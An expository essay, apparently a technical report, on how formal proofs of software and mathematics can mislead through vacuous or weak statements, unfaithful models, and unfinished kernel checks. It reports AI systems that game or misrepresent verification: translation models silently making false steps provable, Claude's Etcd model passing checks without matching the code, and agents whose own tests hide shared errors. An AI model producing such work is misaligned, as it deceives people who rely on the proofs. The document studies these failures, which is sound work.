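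    (header  : 8 ≤ buf.size)     -- the buffer holds a full header
    (oneWord : buf.size ≤ 4) :   -- the buffer fits in one machine word
    badRead buf i ≠ .outOfRange := by
  exfalso; omega
```

Each precondition is plausible on its own, and in a real project they might be in different files, but together they require a size of at least 8 and at most 4. The proof derives a contradiction from them, and anything follows from a contradiction, so it never uses the definition of `badRead`. Such a theorem is called vacuous. A reviewer can check for this by replacing the conclusion with `False` and running the same proof. If the proof still succeeds, the theorem doesn't cover any calls.

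AI systems write statements like this. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from the FaithformBench paper by Cornish and others, who gave translation models deliberately wrong steps to formalise. One step was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model Kimina declared `x` to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step became provable. Cornish and others found silent corrections of this kind in every specially trained translation model they tested, most often in the models that were best at translating correct statements.

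Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem also goes wrong over natural numbers, but with the opposite effect. It reads:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so `a = b = c = 0` with `n = 3` is a counterexample to this statement, even though it looks right. The statement compiles, but no proof of it can compile. A statement that is accidentally too strong therefore wastes the producer's time, while one that is accidentally too weak can reach the recipient with a valid proof.

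The second flawed statement has a precondition that many calls satisfy, but it leaves out the dangerous one:

```
theorem badRead_safe₂ (buf : Array UInt8) (i : Nat)
    (h : i < buf.size) :
    badRead buf i ≠ .outOfRange := by
  simp [badRead, rawRead, h, Nat.le_of_lt h]
```

The theorem is true because the function goes wrong only at `i = buf.size`, which the precondition excludes. Replacing the conclusion with `False` does not expose this flaw, since the precondition is satisfiable. The reviewer has to check whether anything guarantees that the precondition holds. It is legitimate if a separate theorem shows that every caller checks the index first. But if callers pass on numbers from the network, the precondition excludes the very input an attacker would send. Deleting the size test from the function also exposes the flaw, because the theorem remains provable and so cannot be evidence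 that the test is right.

The third flaw is in the arithmetic:

```
def readNext (buf : Array UInt8) (i : Nat) : Outcome :=
  if i + 1 ≤ buf.size then rawRead buf i else .refused

theorem readNext_safe (buf : Array UInt8) (i : Nat) :
    readNext buf i ≠ .outOfRange := by
  by_cases h : i < buf.size <;>
    simp [readNext, rawRead, Nat.add_one_le_iff, h]
```

For natural numbers, `i + 1 ≤ buf.size` means the same as `i < buf.size`, so the function is safe, and the theorem has no preconditions. But suppose the real program is in C and stores `i` as an unsigned 32-bit number. At the largest value, 4,294,967,295, adding 1 wraps around to 0, so the test passes for every buffer and the program reads about four gigabytes beyond the start of the buffer. A reviewer finds this flaw by comparing the number types in the model with those in the code, or by running both at the largest and smallest values.

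The fix is to include machine arithmetic in the model. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes a project in which agents copied functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean. Where the C source adds or subtracts unsigned numbers, the Lean copy uses operations that wrap around at 2^64, as the C code does.

### Valid proofs of faulty software

The FrodoKEM encoding error in Philipp's SPARK project is a real defect of this kind. The scheme comes in several sizes. One routine packs a message into a list of numbers, and the agent wrote it to put two bits into each, which is correct only for the smallest size. The code met every proof obligation because the obligations only ruled out run-time errors, and a wrong encoding does not cause one. For the smallest size, it also passed the known-answer tests, which compare a program's output byte for byte with published results.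 The tests for the larger sizes exposed the error.

In the same project, an agent swapped two fields in the formula that derives keys for SSH, the protocol for secure remote login. All proof obligations passed again, and so did the opening handshake, which does not depend on the order of those fields. But the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. In both cases the evidence of the error came from outside the project. Philipp warns that when an agent writes both the code and its tests, they can share a wrong assumption and the tests will still pass.

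Sometimes the theorem is adequate but covers only part of the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes lean-zip, a compression library. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. In more than 105 million test runs, kirancodes' agent found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find an overflow in the Lean runtime and a way to crash the program with a 156-byte ZIP file. The file's header lists the size of the contents as several exabytes, and the program tries to allocate that much memory.

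No theorem covers the code that reads ZIP headers, so this crash doesn't contradict any of lean-zip's proofs. A reviewer could have found the gap by listing the source files that handle untrusted input and looking for a theorem about each. The round-trip theorem is also narrower than it seems. Taken alone, it would hold for a "compressor" that leaves its input unchanged, and it applies only to files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker would send other files.

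Gaps like these existed before AI-written proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers, and found 16 (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, although many known bugs in comparable unverified systems are protocol bugs.

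Most of the bugs in the connecting layer came from wrong assumptions about the environment. One server assumed that a single read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when it got half of one. In another case, verified code ran out of stack memory after one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the model did not limit memory.

Neither specification bug made the current software misbehave, but both would have let faulty software pass verification. In a system called Chapar, an assertion in a client program repeated the condition of the `if` around it, so it could never fail. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server to turn off its protection against duplicate requests, and it still verified. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the omission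 and did not understand the guarantee to include this requirement. They then documented the omission in the source code. Whether or not the guarantee should include the requirement, a user who expected each payment to happen only once would have needed to know that the specification left it out.

### Moving the proof down to machine code

A theorem about machine code removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, but its program model has to describe the processor and the operating system.

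Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes such a model for ordinary PC hardware. Zellic and V12 built it in Lean for single-threaded programs running under Linux on 64-bit x86 processors, and proved a security property of a complete program. x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V, the simpler design used for the fuzz-test theorems. Before a plain C program reaches its own code, it runs the start-up code of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. That start-up code executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the equivalent on RISC-V with a smaller library. It also compares text, using a routine that glibc selects for the processor. On Zellic's machine, that routine has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the simple RISC-V version.

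Because of this complexity, the theorem has many assumptions:

- The processor matches the one in Zellic's development machine.
- A small block of code that Linux places in every process is either absent or identical to the one on the test system.
- The kernel never refuses the program's requests for memory.
- Nothing outside the process interferes with it.
- The user has not set any of glibc's tuning options.

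The theorem guarantees that every run reaching `main`, where the program's own code starts, ends in a specified way. It also allows runs that crash during start-up, but restricts what those runs may output. This may be enough for a user worried about leaked data, but it leaves a gap for one who needs the program to be available.

Leip argues that the exchange is worthwhile because one processor model serves programs from every compiler and language, so the work of validating it is spread over many proofs. Keles agrees that compilers have many bugs and that machine semantics are presumably simpler than those of a high-level language, but considers what must still be trusted "still huge" and in need of its own validation. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's work on xv6 supports the call for validation because it uncovered a bug in the official RISC-V model. A bug in a shared model could also affect every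 theorem that uses it.

### Testing the model and the statement

The most direct way to test an executable program model is to run it and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. Andrews and Zhang's agents did this for every Python function they copied, on tens of thousands of inputs, before trying to prove anything about it. Tolmach and Klaus recommend the same method, but note that it does not prove the model and the program equivalent. Random inputs would probably miss the error in `readNext`, for example, because only one of about 4.3 billion index values triggers it. Testers therefore add the extreme values by hand.

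Models of concurrent systems need a different test, because the same input can lead to many different runs. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents write models of databases and similar software. The agents add logging to the real program, record its runs, and check whether the model permits each one. A safety proof about a model applies to the program only if the model permits everything the program can do, so if the model forbids a recorded run, the proof doesn't cover the program.

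An agent could pass the test by loosening the model until it permits everything, so Specula also explores the states the model can reach. If the model is too loose, some of those states will break the required properties. Specula tries to reproduce each violation in the real code, and if it can't, the model or the stated property may be wrong. A model that is too loose wastes effort but does not endanger a recipient, because a proof that covers too many runs still covers the real ones.

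The recorded runs are necessary because AI-written models often describe a textbook version of the software. Tolmach and Klaus report that a benchmark team asked Claude to model how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Such specifications from leading AI models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

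A reviewer can test the statement by planting bugs in the code, such as by deleting the size check from `badRead`. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) states that correct code should satisfy a faithful specification and incorrect code should fail it. If incorrect code passes, the specification may be too weak, or its author may have copied the bug from the code.

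Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that plants bugs automatically by disabling conditions, updates or whole statements. It rediscovered the IronFleet omission, but needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts in the three functions they tried. Several changes had to match before the altered program would verify again.

In the solver-checker project, Philipp used a larger set of planted bugs. Verification rejected 396 of the 492 altered programs that compiled, or about 80%. Of the other 96, 19 were in example functions whose specification was missing or too weak to exclude the change. Some of the others did not point to a weak specification. Ten behaved the same as the original, and 32 only made a checker reject more than it should, which its specification deliberately allowed.

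Another group of survivors exposed a more serious gap. Some changes to the code that prints the verdict passed verification, including one that made the program print "verified" for every proof it rejected. The theorem covered the checker's decision but not the line of text that the user reads. After Philipp extended the proofs to that step, verification caught all 23 planted bugs of this type. Planted bugs only test for faults that a person thought of or a tool generated.

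The test for preconditions is to prove that at least one input satisfies them all. `badRead_safe₁` fails this test, while `badRead_safe₂` passes with any buffer of size 4 and index 2. A single example therefore shows only that the theorem covers at least one input. Logging real calls to the function and checking each against the preconditions is more informative, because the theorem doesn't apply to any call that violates one.

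A reviewer can also test the specification by trying to prove something about it that should be false. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with a simple counter's and proved that the counter could reach any value after a single operation. No reasonable counter does that, so IronFleet's specification must allow the system to execute the same operation more than once. This method takes more skill than planting bugs, but it doesn't require access to the implementation.

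### Second statements and second readers

If two people write the statement separately from the same requirements, a prover can try to show that the two versions are equivalent. If the proof fails, at least one version may contain a mistake. Philipp's project uses a related method in which agents write each specification in both Isabelle and the notation of Verus, and other agents build a checker from each version. The project then runs both checkers on the same inputs, and differences in their results reveal many errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

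The two versions are less independent than they appear, because the agents who write the second one read the first. Even fully separate authors can make the same error if they both copy it from the source document. Philipp's agents wrote specifications for solver input from the published standard, SMT-LIB, and reviews found mistakes in the standard itself. One definition has a misplaced parenthesis, and another, taken literally, disagrees with the solver Z3 on 12,867 inputs.

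Amster and colleagues studied how well language models can compare a formal statement with its requirement. A model that has just processed the requirement "sort a list" tends to interpret the next specification as sorting, whatever it actually says. Their tool therefore has one model translate the formal statement into English without access to the requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement. In one test case, the function was supposed to remove the first element of an array. The translation described "all elements except the last one", and the second model flagged the mismatch. People can use the same method in step 3 of the review by having someone who has not read the requirements write the restatement.

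The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requirement and statement in four formal languages. It includes 182 faulty pairs in Dafny, and the code still verifies in all of them. The score is the average of the percentage of faithful statements that the tool accepts and the percentage of faulty ones that it catches. The two-step method scored 88% to 93%, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both texts at once.

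Most of the improvement, however, came from fewer false alarms. When Amster and colleagues gave the single model the same list of hints as their tool, it caught 95.9% of the faulty Lean statements, while the two-step method caught 88.4%. For someone deciding whether to run software, a missed fault usually does more harm than a false alarm, so it makes sense to use both methods and have a person read every statement that either one flags. The percentages may not hold for real software, because the Dafny programs are textbook exercises and the other statements come from a mathematics competition.

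Philipp's project involved reviewing a harder text. Verus translates a program through several intermediate languages before it calls a solver. The agents wrote a formal definition of what the last of these languages means, and a validator that compares Verus's translation with that definition. The definition went through six independent reviews before Philipp froze it. Four of them found that it was wrong, even though the validator had reported full success every time.

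The reviewers supplied concrete counterexamples, some showing that the definition allowed false axioms and others that it confused two names. In the fourth round, a reviewer found that two trusted programs split the same text into symbols differently, so a false result could pass both. The project now compares how the two programs read millions of generated inputs, and keeps each counterexample as a test that must fail.

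Tests written by the producing agents were also weak. One trusted parser, which reads formulas about machine numbers, had no second implementation to compare it with. The agents' tests missed 15 of the 18 bugs that a reviewer planted in it, and three of those 15 could have led to false verdicts, for example by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". It took 101 new tests to catch all 18.

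Almost all the reviewers in this project were copies of one AI model. Philipp calls them independent because they ran separately and could not see each other's output, but acknowledges that this does not make their errors independent. If the model misreads a sentence in a standard, the author and all six reviewers may misread it the same way. This would be a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several checks. Philipp suggests using a model from a second family for one member of each pair. A human reviewer who knows the application would also help by supplying facts that are not in the files.

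Automatic review also has a theoretical limit. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, so no algorithm can do it for every text. They also show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof published with it. A mismatch between the proofs matters little to someone who only needs the formal theorem, because the kernel checks the formal proof, but a mismatch between the formal and written statements matters a great deal. The impossibility result concerns all possible texts, however, while a reviewer has one requirement to interpret and can often ask its author what it means.

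### Whether the statement is now the bottleneck

As proofs become easier to produce, several researchers argue that choosing what to prove has become the hard part. Lim and colleagues call the gap between what a theorem seems to guarantee and what it does guarantee the "dominant risk". Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose Lean versions of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5%. They also cite a study of AI-written Verus specifications in which AI reviewers missed a quarter of the faults.

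Keles also argues that when verification took years, researchers staked their reputations on choosing a meaningful property, and other experts reviewed the work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, and expert review of this kind cannot keep up.

Many useful safety properties, however, are short. Stating that a program never crashes doesn't require describing what the program is for, and a tool can generate the statement, as in the fuzz-test project. The model of the processor and operating system is longer, but it is the same for every program, so many users can share the work of reviewing it. The results from lean-zip and the 2017 study also suggest that software rarely fails in the parts the proofs cover.

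Lim and colleagues still use a short statement for their proposed harnesses, namely that the program never reaches an error. But each harness has to encode which sequences of calls are legal. Reading from a stream before opening it, for example, is the caller's mistake, and a crash there would make the theorem false without revealing a bug in the library. In their project, agents extract these rules from the code and documentation, and the researchers check the harnesses by hand. If a rule excludes a legal call, the theorem has the same flaw as `badRead_safe₂`.

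A short property reduces the reviewer's work but doesn't eliminate it, because the difficult choices are then in the harness and the model. It also guarantees less. The faulty FrodoKEM code never crashed, but a recipient who needed it to encrypt correctly would have needed proof of a much longer statement.

Keles would stop calling software "formally verified" and name the property and its conditions each time. For `readItem`, the description would be "verified never to read outside the buffer, in a single-threaded model with unlimited index values". A user whose program has several threads can then see that the theorem does not cover it.

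## Finding out how much has been checked, and by whom

A recipient who knows which property is claimed still doesn't know how far the checking has gone or who did it. A producer could call `readItem_safe` "verified" after one successful compile on a laptop, or after strangers have rebuilt the files and checked them with a second kernel. A more informative status would give the theorem, the check, who ran it, the version of the files and the date.

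### A ladder of statuses

Going down this table, the evidence that a proof is valid gets stronger:

| Status | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text generated | The files | Everything, including whether the text is well-formed Lean or Rocq |
| Source compiles with placeholders | A build log with warnings about `sorry` or `Admitted` | Every theorem that depends on a gap |
| Source compiles without placeholders | A clean build log that covers the main theorem's file | Extra axioms, and steps that bypassed the kernel |
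| Official kernel accepts, producer's run | A log of a full kernel check, with the main theorem's axioms | Whether the producer's machine and report are reliable |
| An outsider rebuilds the proof | The outsider's own log, and a hash of the result | Bugs in the official kernel, since everyone has used the same one |
| An external kernel accepts | The kernel's version and verdict, and a hash of the file it read | Faults that the kernels share, and whether the statement is adequate |

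A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents. If two people get the same hash, they almost certainly have the same file.

Checking status applies to each theorem separately, because a project can contain a fully checked lemma and a main theorem that still rests on a placeholder. A successful build doesn't show that Lean checked the main theorem, because Lean's build command normally compiles only the files that the project's root file imports, directly or indirectly. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists this as a separate point to confirm.

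Compiling a Lean file normally includes a kernel check of every proof in it. A replay, in which the kernel checks all the finished proof objects again, is still worth running. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), about a large collaboration in algebra, points out that users can add declarations to Lean's environment without a type check. The collaboration therefore replayed everything from scratch. According to Lean's manual, a replay also catches bugs in how Lean keeps track of accepted proofs, for example when it processes several at once.

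Some proofs contain steps that a replay cannot cover. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a proof that runs large computations as compiled code, which is 100 to 1,000 times faster than running them in the kernel. Lean accepts the results without a kernel check, so the user must also trust two compilers and an arithmetic library. In a toy test where the compiled code was older than its definition, Lean accepted a proof of a false statement. The theorem's list of axioms shows when a proof relies on compiled code in this way, and the paper provides a second proof that uses only the kernel.

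Outsiders who rebuild a proof with the official kernel no longer depend on the producer's word, but any bug in that kernel affects their check too. Lean's developers therefore also recommend external kernels, as Breitner notes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). A producer can also run an external kernel before any outsider has built the files, so a status should always include who ran the check.

For Dafny, Verus and SPARK, which normally produce no proof object, the strongest ordinary status is that an outsider has rerun the tool.

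A proof's status as checked can also go out of date. *The Footprint Moved*, from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, reports a review of the site's 26 Lean files, which the site had presented as machine-checked. Two no longer compiled under the newest Lean release, and Lean listed an additional standard axiom for eight theorems in other files, although nobody had changed the files. All but one of the site's 25 sets of instructions for repeating the checks left out the Lean version.

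### An itemised status for a 17-million-line proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The theorem has nothing to do with software, but recipients of a software proof in Lean would run the same checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the status of each check that same day, while some were still running. Among the entries at 22:05 UTC were these:

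| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| All 175,187 modules (source files) compile | Passed |
| The five main theorems use only the three standard axioms | Passed |
| Lean's kernel replays each compiled module | Passed |
| Two external kernels, nanoda and con-leche, read the full export | Accepted |
| Lean's kernel reads the full export | Running, no verdict |
| Older versions of con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36 | Declined |
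| lean4lean, as shipped with Lean 4.36 | Not applicable |

The export is a data file with all the finished proof objects, which a kernel can read without running any of the producer's code. "Declined" means that the older kernels did not support one kind of definition in the proof and gave no verdict. The newer con-leche supports it and accepted the proof. The copy of lean4lean shipped with Lean 4.36 could not read files from the older Lean release that the proof uses, but a copy built for that release accepted every module.

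The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same export. The statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked this export. But Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on the morning of 22 November the official kernel's runs on the full export still had no verdict. Perhaps someone else's run had finished, or the statement was referring to the replay of the separate modules. A reader needs an itemised list of the checks to work out that the discrepancy makes little difference to the case for this proof, because the official kernel had accepted every module and several external kernels had accepted the export.

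### Why checking lags behind an announcement

Elaboration, the stage that turns source text into proof objects, takes most of the time in a build. Tactics such as `simp` search for a proof and may try many steps that fail. The finished proof object contains only the steps that worked, so replaying it takes far less time.

Replays can therefore be quick. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the con-leche kernel rechecks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds using eight threads. Con-leche read the whole Riemann export in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, while nanoda took 28 minutes on 80. Lean's own kernel uses a single thread for an export, so its runs were still going when the others had finished.

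A recipient can skip elaboration by downloading someone else's export. The kernel checks every proof in it, so the recipient doesn't have to trust whoever made it. The recipient still has to confirm that the export contains the right theorem. Sutherland's export is a 7.7 GB download that unpacks to 61.6 GB, and con-leche needs about 50 GB of memory to check it.

#### The Fermat proof

A check can run out of memory before it runs out of time. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic made precise claims about its own run: Lean had checked the finished proof, the proof used only the three standard axioms, and a comparison tool had matched its statement with Mathlib's.

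Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at the files. He tried to compile them in an isolated sandbox, but the computer quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard recounts on Xena that he told Anthropic he couldn't make any claim about the proof until it compiled. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

The Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) reports that even on that machine it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib, and that the statement comparison also succeeded. The number of files adds to the work. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 modules in the proof, on top of 8,312 in Mathlib.

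Buzzard leads a project to formalise the same theorem and was "99.9% sure" that the mathematical proof was right. That confidence didn't justify vouching for these files, which could have had a gap even though the theorem is true. Buzzard's run meant that someone other than the producer had rebuilt the proof. Anthropic supplied the machine, so the check was not fully independent, but the files are public and anyone with similar hardware can repeat it.

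#### Memory and deferred proofs

Software proofs run into the same limits. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes agents that wrote Rocq proofs about parts of a widely used compression library. While an agent works on one goal, Rocq keeps all the other goals of that proof in memory. If the agent adds a lemma near the top of a file, Rocq has to reprocess everything between the lemma and the main proof. Langley notes in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that a complicated enough proof can make a checker use vast amounts of memory.

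Developers cope with slow proof checking by postponing it. Rocq's `-vos` mode compiles a file's definitions and theorem statements but skips the proofs that end in `Qed`. A later pass, `-vok`, checks them. Isabelle's `skip_proofs` option treats every proof as if it were `sorry`. Anthropic's agents kept theorem statements and proofs in separate files, which made compilation faster.

All of this is sensible during development. But a clean log from Isabelle with `skip_proofs` on is no better than a log with placeholders, even though a search of the source files would find no `sorry`. The recipient needs to see the exact command and options that produced a log.

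#### How size matters

De Moura gives these sizes for some of the largest Lean libraries in October 2026:

| Library | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million |
| Tau Ceti, an AI-written mathematics library | over 3 million |
| Anthropic's Fermat proof | over 13 million |
| A proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem | over 50 million |
| Libraries that the Lean community has proposed | over 1 billion |

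De Moura writes that the current approach to external kernels does not scale to developments of this size. Five weeks later, external kernels accepted the 17-million-line Riemann proof, so the practical limit is higher than the Fermat proof's size. The largest libraries could still be too big for external kernels to check. If exports grew in proportion to the number of lines, a billion-line library would unpack to about 3.6 terabytes. De Moura says Lean needs a more compact export format and external kernels that recheck only what has changed.

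The fuzz-test proofs from the second section total far more than 17 million lines, but they cover 239 separate entry points. A recipient who uses one library can check the proofs for that library alone.

Many software proofs are small enough to check on an ordinary computer. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) presents proofs about programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, including a 95,581-line proof about a currency exchange. Checks of the library ran on a 10-core Apple machine with 24 GB of memory. The slowest file took 139 seconds to elaborate, and the largest certificate took 279 seconds to check. If a proof of that size has no outside check a month after its release, the reason is probably that nobody has tried to check it, not that a check is still running.

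### What a partial check establishes

An incomplete check is still useful. In *Checking large AI generated projects*, a forum thread started by Rute (2025), Mario Carneiro explains that checking one module shows its contents are correct if its imports are. People can therefore check modules in any order, or on different machines, and combine the results. The main theorem holds once every module it depends on has passed.

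Suppose a program reads messages that consist of a header and a series of records, and uses `readItem` for every read. The proof that it never reads outside the buffer has ten lemmas, counting the main theorem as the last. The checker has accepted nine proofs and is still working on lemma 5:

| | Lemma | Relies on | Own proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `readItem` never reads outside the buffer | none | accepted | established |
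| 2 | The header has a fixed length | none | accepted | established |
| 3 | A record's length field is at most 255 | none | accepted | established |
| 4 | Reading the header is safe | 1, 2 | accepted | established |
| 5 | Skipping a record never moves past the end | 2, 3 | running | open |
| 6 | Decoding one record is safe | 1, 3 | accepted | established |
| 7 | Reading the first record is safe | 4, 6 | accepted | established |
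| 8 | The position stays in range after any number of records | 5 | accepted | true if 5 is |
| 9 | Reading every later record is safe | 6, 8 | accepted | true if 5 is |
| 10 | The program never reads outside the buffer | 7, 9 | accepted | true if 5 is |

A producer could truthfully report that 90% of the proofs have passed even though the main theorem is not yet established. The theorem's own proof has passed, but that shows only that the theorem follows from lemmas 7 and 9. The six established lemmas don't depend on lemma 5, so they will remain established even if its proof fails.

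If the checker accepts lemma 5, the main theorem is established and nothing needs a second check. If it rejects the proof but the lemma is true, the producer only has to find another proof of the same statement. In the worst case, lemma 5 is false, for instance because the last record's stated length can exceed the rest of the message. Then the producer has to change the lemma or the program and check lemma 8 again. Lemmas 9 and 10 also need a new check if the wording of lemma 8 changes. A change to the program can also affect established lemmas that mention the changed part.

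The effect of an unchecked lemma depends on its place in the graph. If lemma 1 alone were unchecked, only lemmas 2, 3, 5 and 8 would be established. An unchecked lemma that the main theorem doesn't use wouldn't affect that theorem. In the Fermat project, for example, the final proof uses only 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems that Anthropic's agents proved.

Timeouts count as gaps too. When Sutherland ran lean4lean on the Riemann proof, 175,182 modules passed and five reached the checker's step limit. At that point, lean4lean had not established any theorem that depends on one of those five. All five passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

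Partial results can be combined only if they concern the same files, so Sutherland published a hash of each compiled module to let others check that theirs match. Keeping results up to date takes less work than producing them. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes about 485,000 lines of Lean that prove properties of a small compiler. Lean rebuilds only the modules affected by a change, so after changing one function, one mostly has to recheck just the proof about that function.

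Checking a random sample is a much weaker kind of partial check. For the matrix proof with the compiled computations, the researchers repeated about 1% of the batches by a slower method that does not use the compiled library. They chose the batches by a hash of the batch names, which makes it hard to favour the easy ones. Such a sample would probably reveal a fault that affects many batches, but it would have about a 99% chance of missing a single wrong batch, which could be enough to invalidate the proof.

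### Two ways to report unfinished work

The company Runtime Verification used language models to rewrite a piece of the Linux kernel in the memory-safe language Rust and prove properties of the result in Lean. The code reads the data a USB camera sends to describe itself. The original code has had two serious memory bugs, and attackers used the one from 2024 to unlock phones. The code goes through the data twice, first counting the items to decide how much memory to reserve and then writing them. The 2024 bug occurred because the second pass could write more items than the first had counted.

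Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, gives a separate status for each property:

- Lean has accepted a proof that no input causes undefined behaviour, the class of errors that includes out-of-bounds writes. For safe Rust, much of this holds automatically.
- Lean has also accepted a proof, without placeholders, that the first pass never counts fewer items than the second writes. This rules out the 2024 bug in the rewritten code.
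- The full theorem, that well-formed input never makes the program stop with an error, is unfinished. The missing part is an invariant about how the program moves through the data, which the team has reduced to four named lemmas.

This is the ten-lemma example in practice. Readers who worry about the 2024 bug can see that the core result about it doesn't depend on the four lemmas, and those who need the camera to keep working can see that the relevant theorem is still open. Both can look up the remaining lemmas because the company has published the files.

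An unproved lemma is a risk even when it looks obvious. The team's first version of the counting lemma seemed true until an AI prover found a counterexample in which a running total overflows. The team then added the bounds that valid input guarantees. Klaus also says that the proofs concern the Rust code. The evidence that the Rust version behaves like the original C code comes from testing, which found no differences in 54,019 runs.

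OpenAI's October 2026 release was far larger, with 722 papers on 372 open problems, and much harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the notes accompanying the files warned that the papers were at different stages of verification and that some results without Lean versions "could have issues". These descriptions of the collection are accurate, but they don't give the status of any particular theorem.

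Outsiders had to work that out for themselves. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the papers. In November, Xena put the share of papers with "some Lean code" at around 45%. The weaker wording is needed because this figure includes the 38 or so papers from the previous section whose Lean code does not state the main theorem. Even if every kernel accepted that code, those theorems would still have no formal proof. Buzzard had no reason to expect the other papers to fail, but wrote that for many papers nobody had done all the necessary tests.

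## How much to trust a proof whose check is unfinished

Until an independent check finishes, a recipient has the producer's claim that the proof is correct, perhaps part of a log, and whatever reviewers and tests have found. People who work with formal proofs disagree about how much trust this evidence justifies.

### Two positions

One position is that a proof deserves no credit until the check passes. A language model can write fluently even when its argument is wrong, so an invalid proof can look just like a valid one. For this reason, *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) counts a proof as a success only when the kernel accepts it in the theorem's original project. The main advantage of a formal proof is also that nobody has to judge how reliable its author is, and anyone who accepts one on the author's reputation gives up that advantage. *KAPPA* (2026), which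 describes agents that check statistics papers in Lean, similarly distinguishes a model's direct verdict, which is only text, from Lean files that anyone can rebuild without a model.

The other position is that the producer's record, passed tests and partial checks count as ordinary evidence. In the forum thread that Rute started, the participant GasStationManager was "not too worried" about a large AI-written proof because an earlier project from the same lab had passed a strict check, but still wanted a tool that could check the new one. Safety engineers reason similarly. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating record of earlier, similar systems to support claims about a new one. If 20 earlier proofs from one producer all passed independent checks, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for such records, gives the next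 proof a 21/22 chance of passing, or about 95%, provided it is the same kind of proof.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly answer different questions. A recipient can use a probability to decide whether to start a trial today, but it doesn't justify telling others that a kernel has accepted the proof. Buzzard was therefore right not to vouch for the Fermat files before they compiled.

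### What a report of success is worth

The probabilities and costs in the following calculations are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

Suppose a recipient gives a proof a 90% chance of being valid before hearing the result of the producer's final build. The producer reports success for 99% of valid proofs and for 10% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 such proofs, 900 are valid and 891 of those come with a report of success. Another 100 are invalid, and 10 of those come with one too. A proof with a report of success is therefore valid in 891 of 901 cases:

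```
P(valid | success reported) = 0.90 × 0.99 / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.10) ≈ 98.9%
```

If the producer reports success for half of the invalid proofs, the result falls to 891 of 941, or 94.7%. The starting estimate matters as well:

| The producer reports success for | Starting from 90% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of invalid proofs | 98.9% | 90.8% |
| 50% of invalid proofs | 94.7% | 66.4% |
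| 99% of invalid proofs | 90% | 50% |

In the last row, the producer reports success equally often for valid and invalid proofs, so the report adds nothing.

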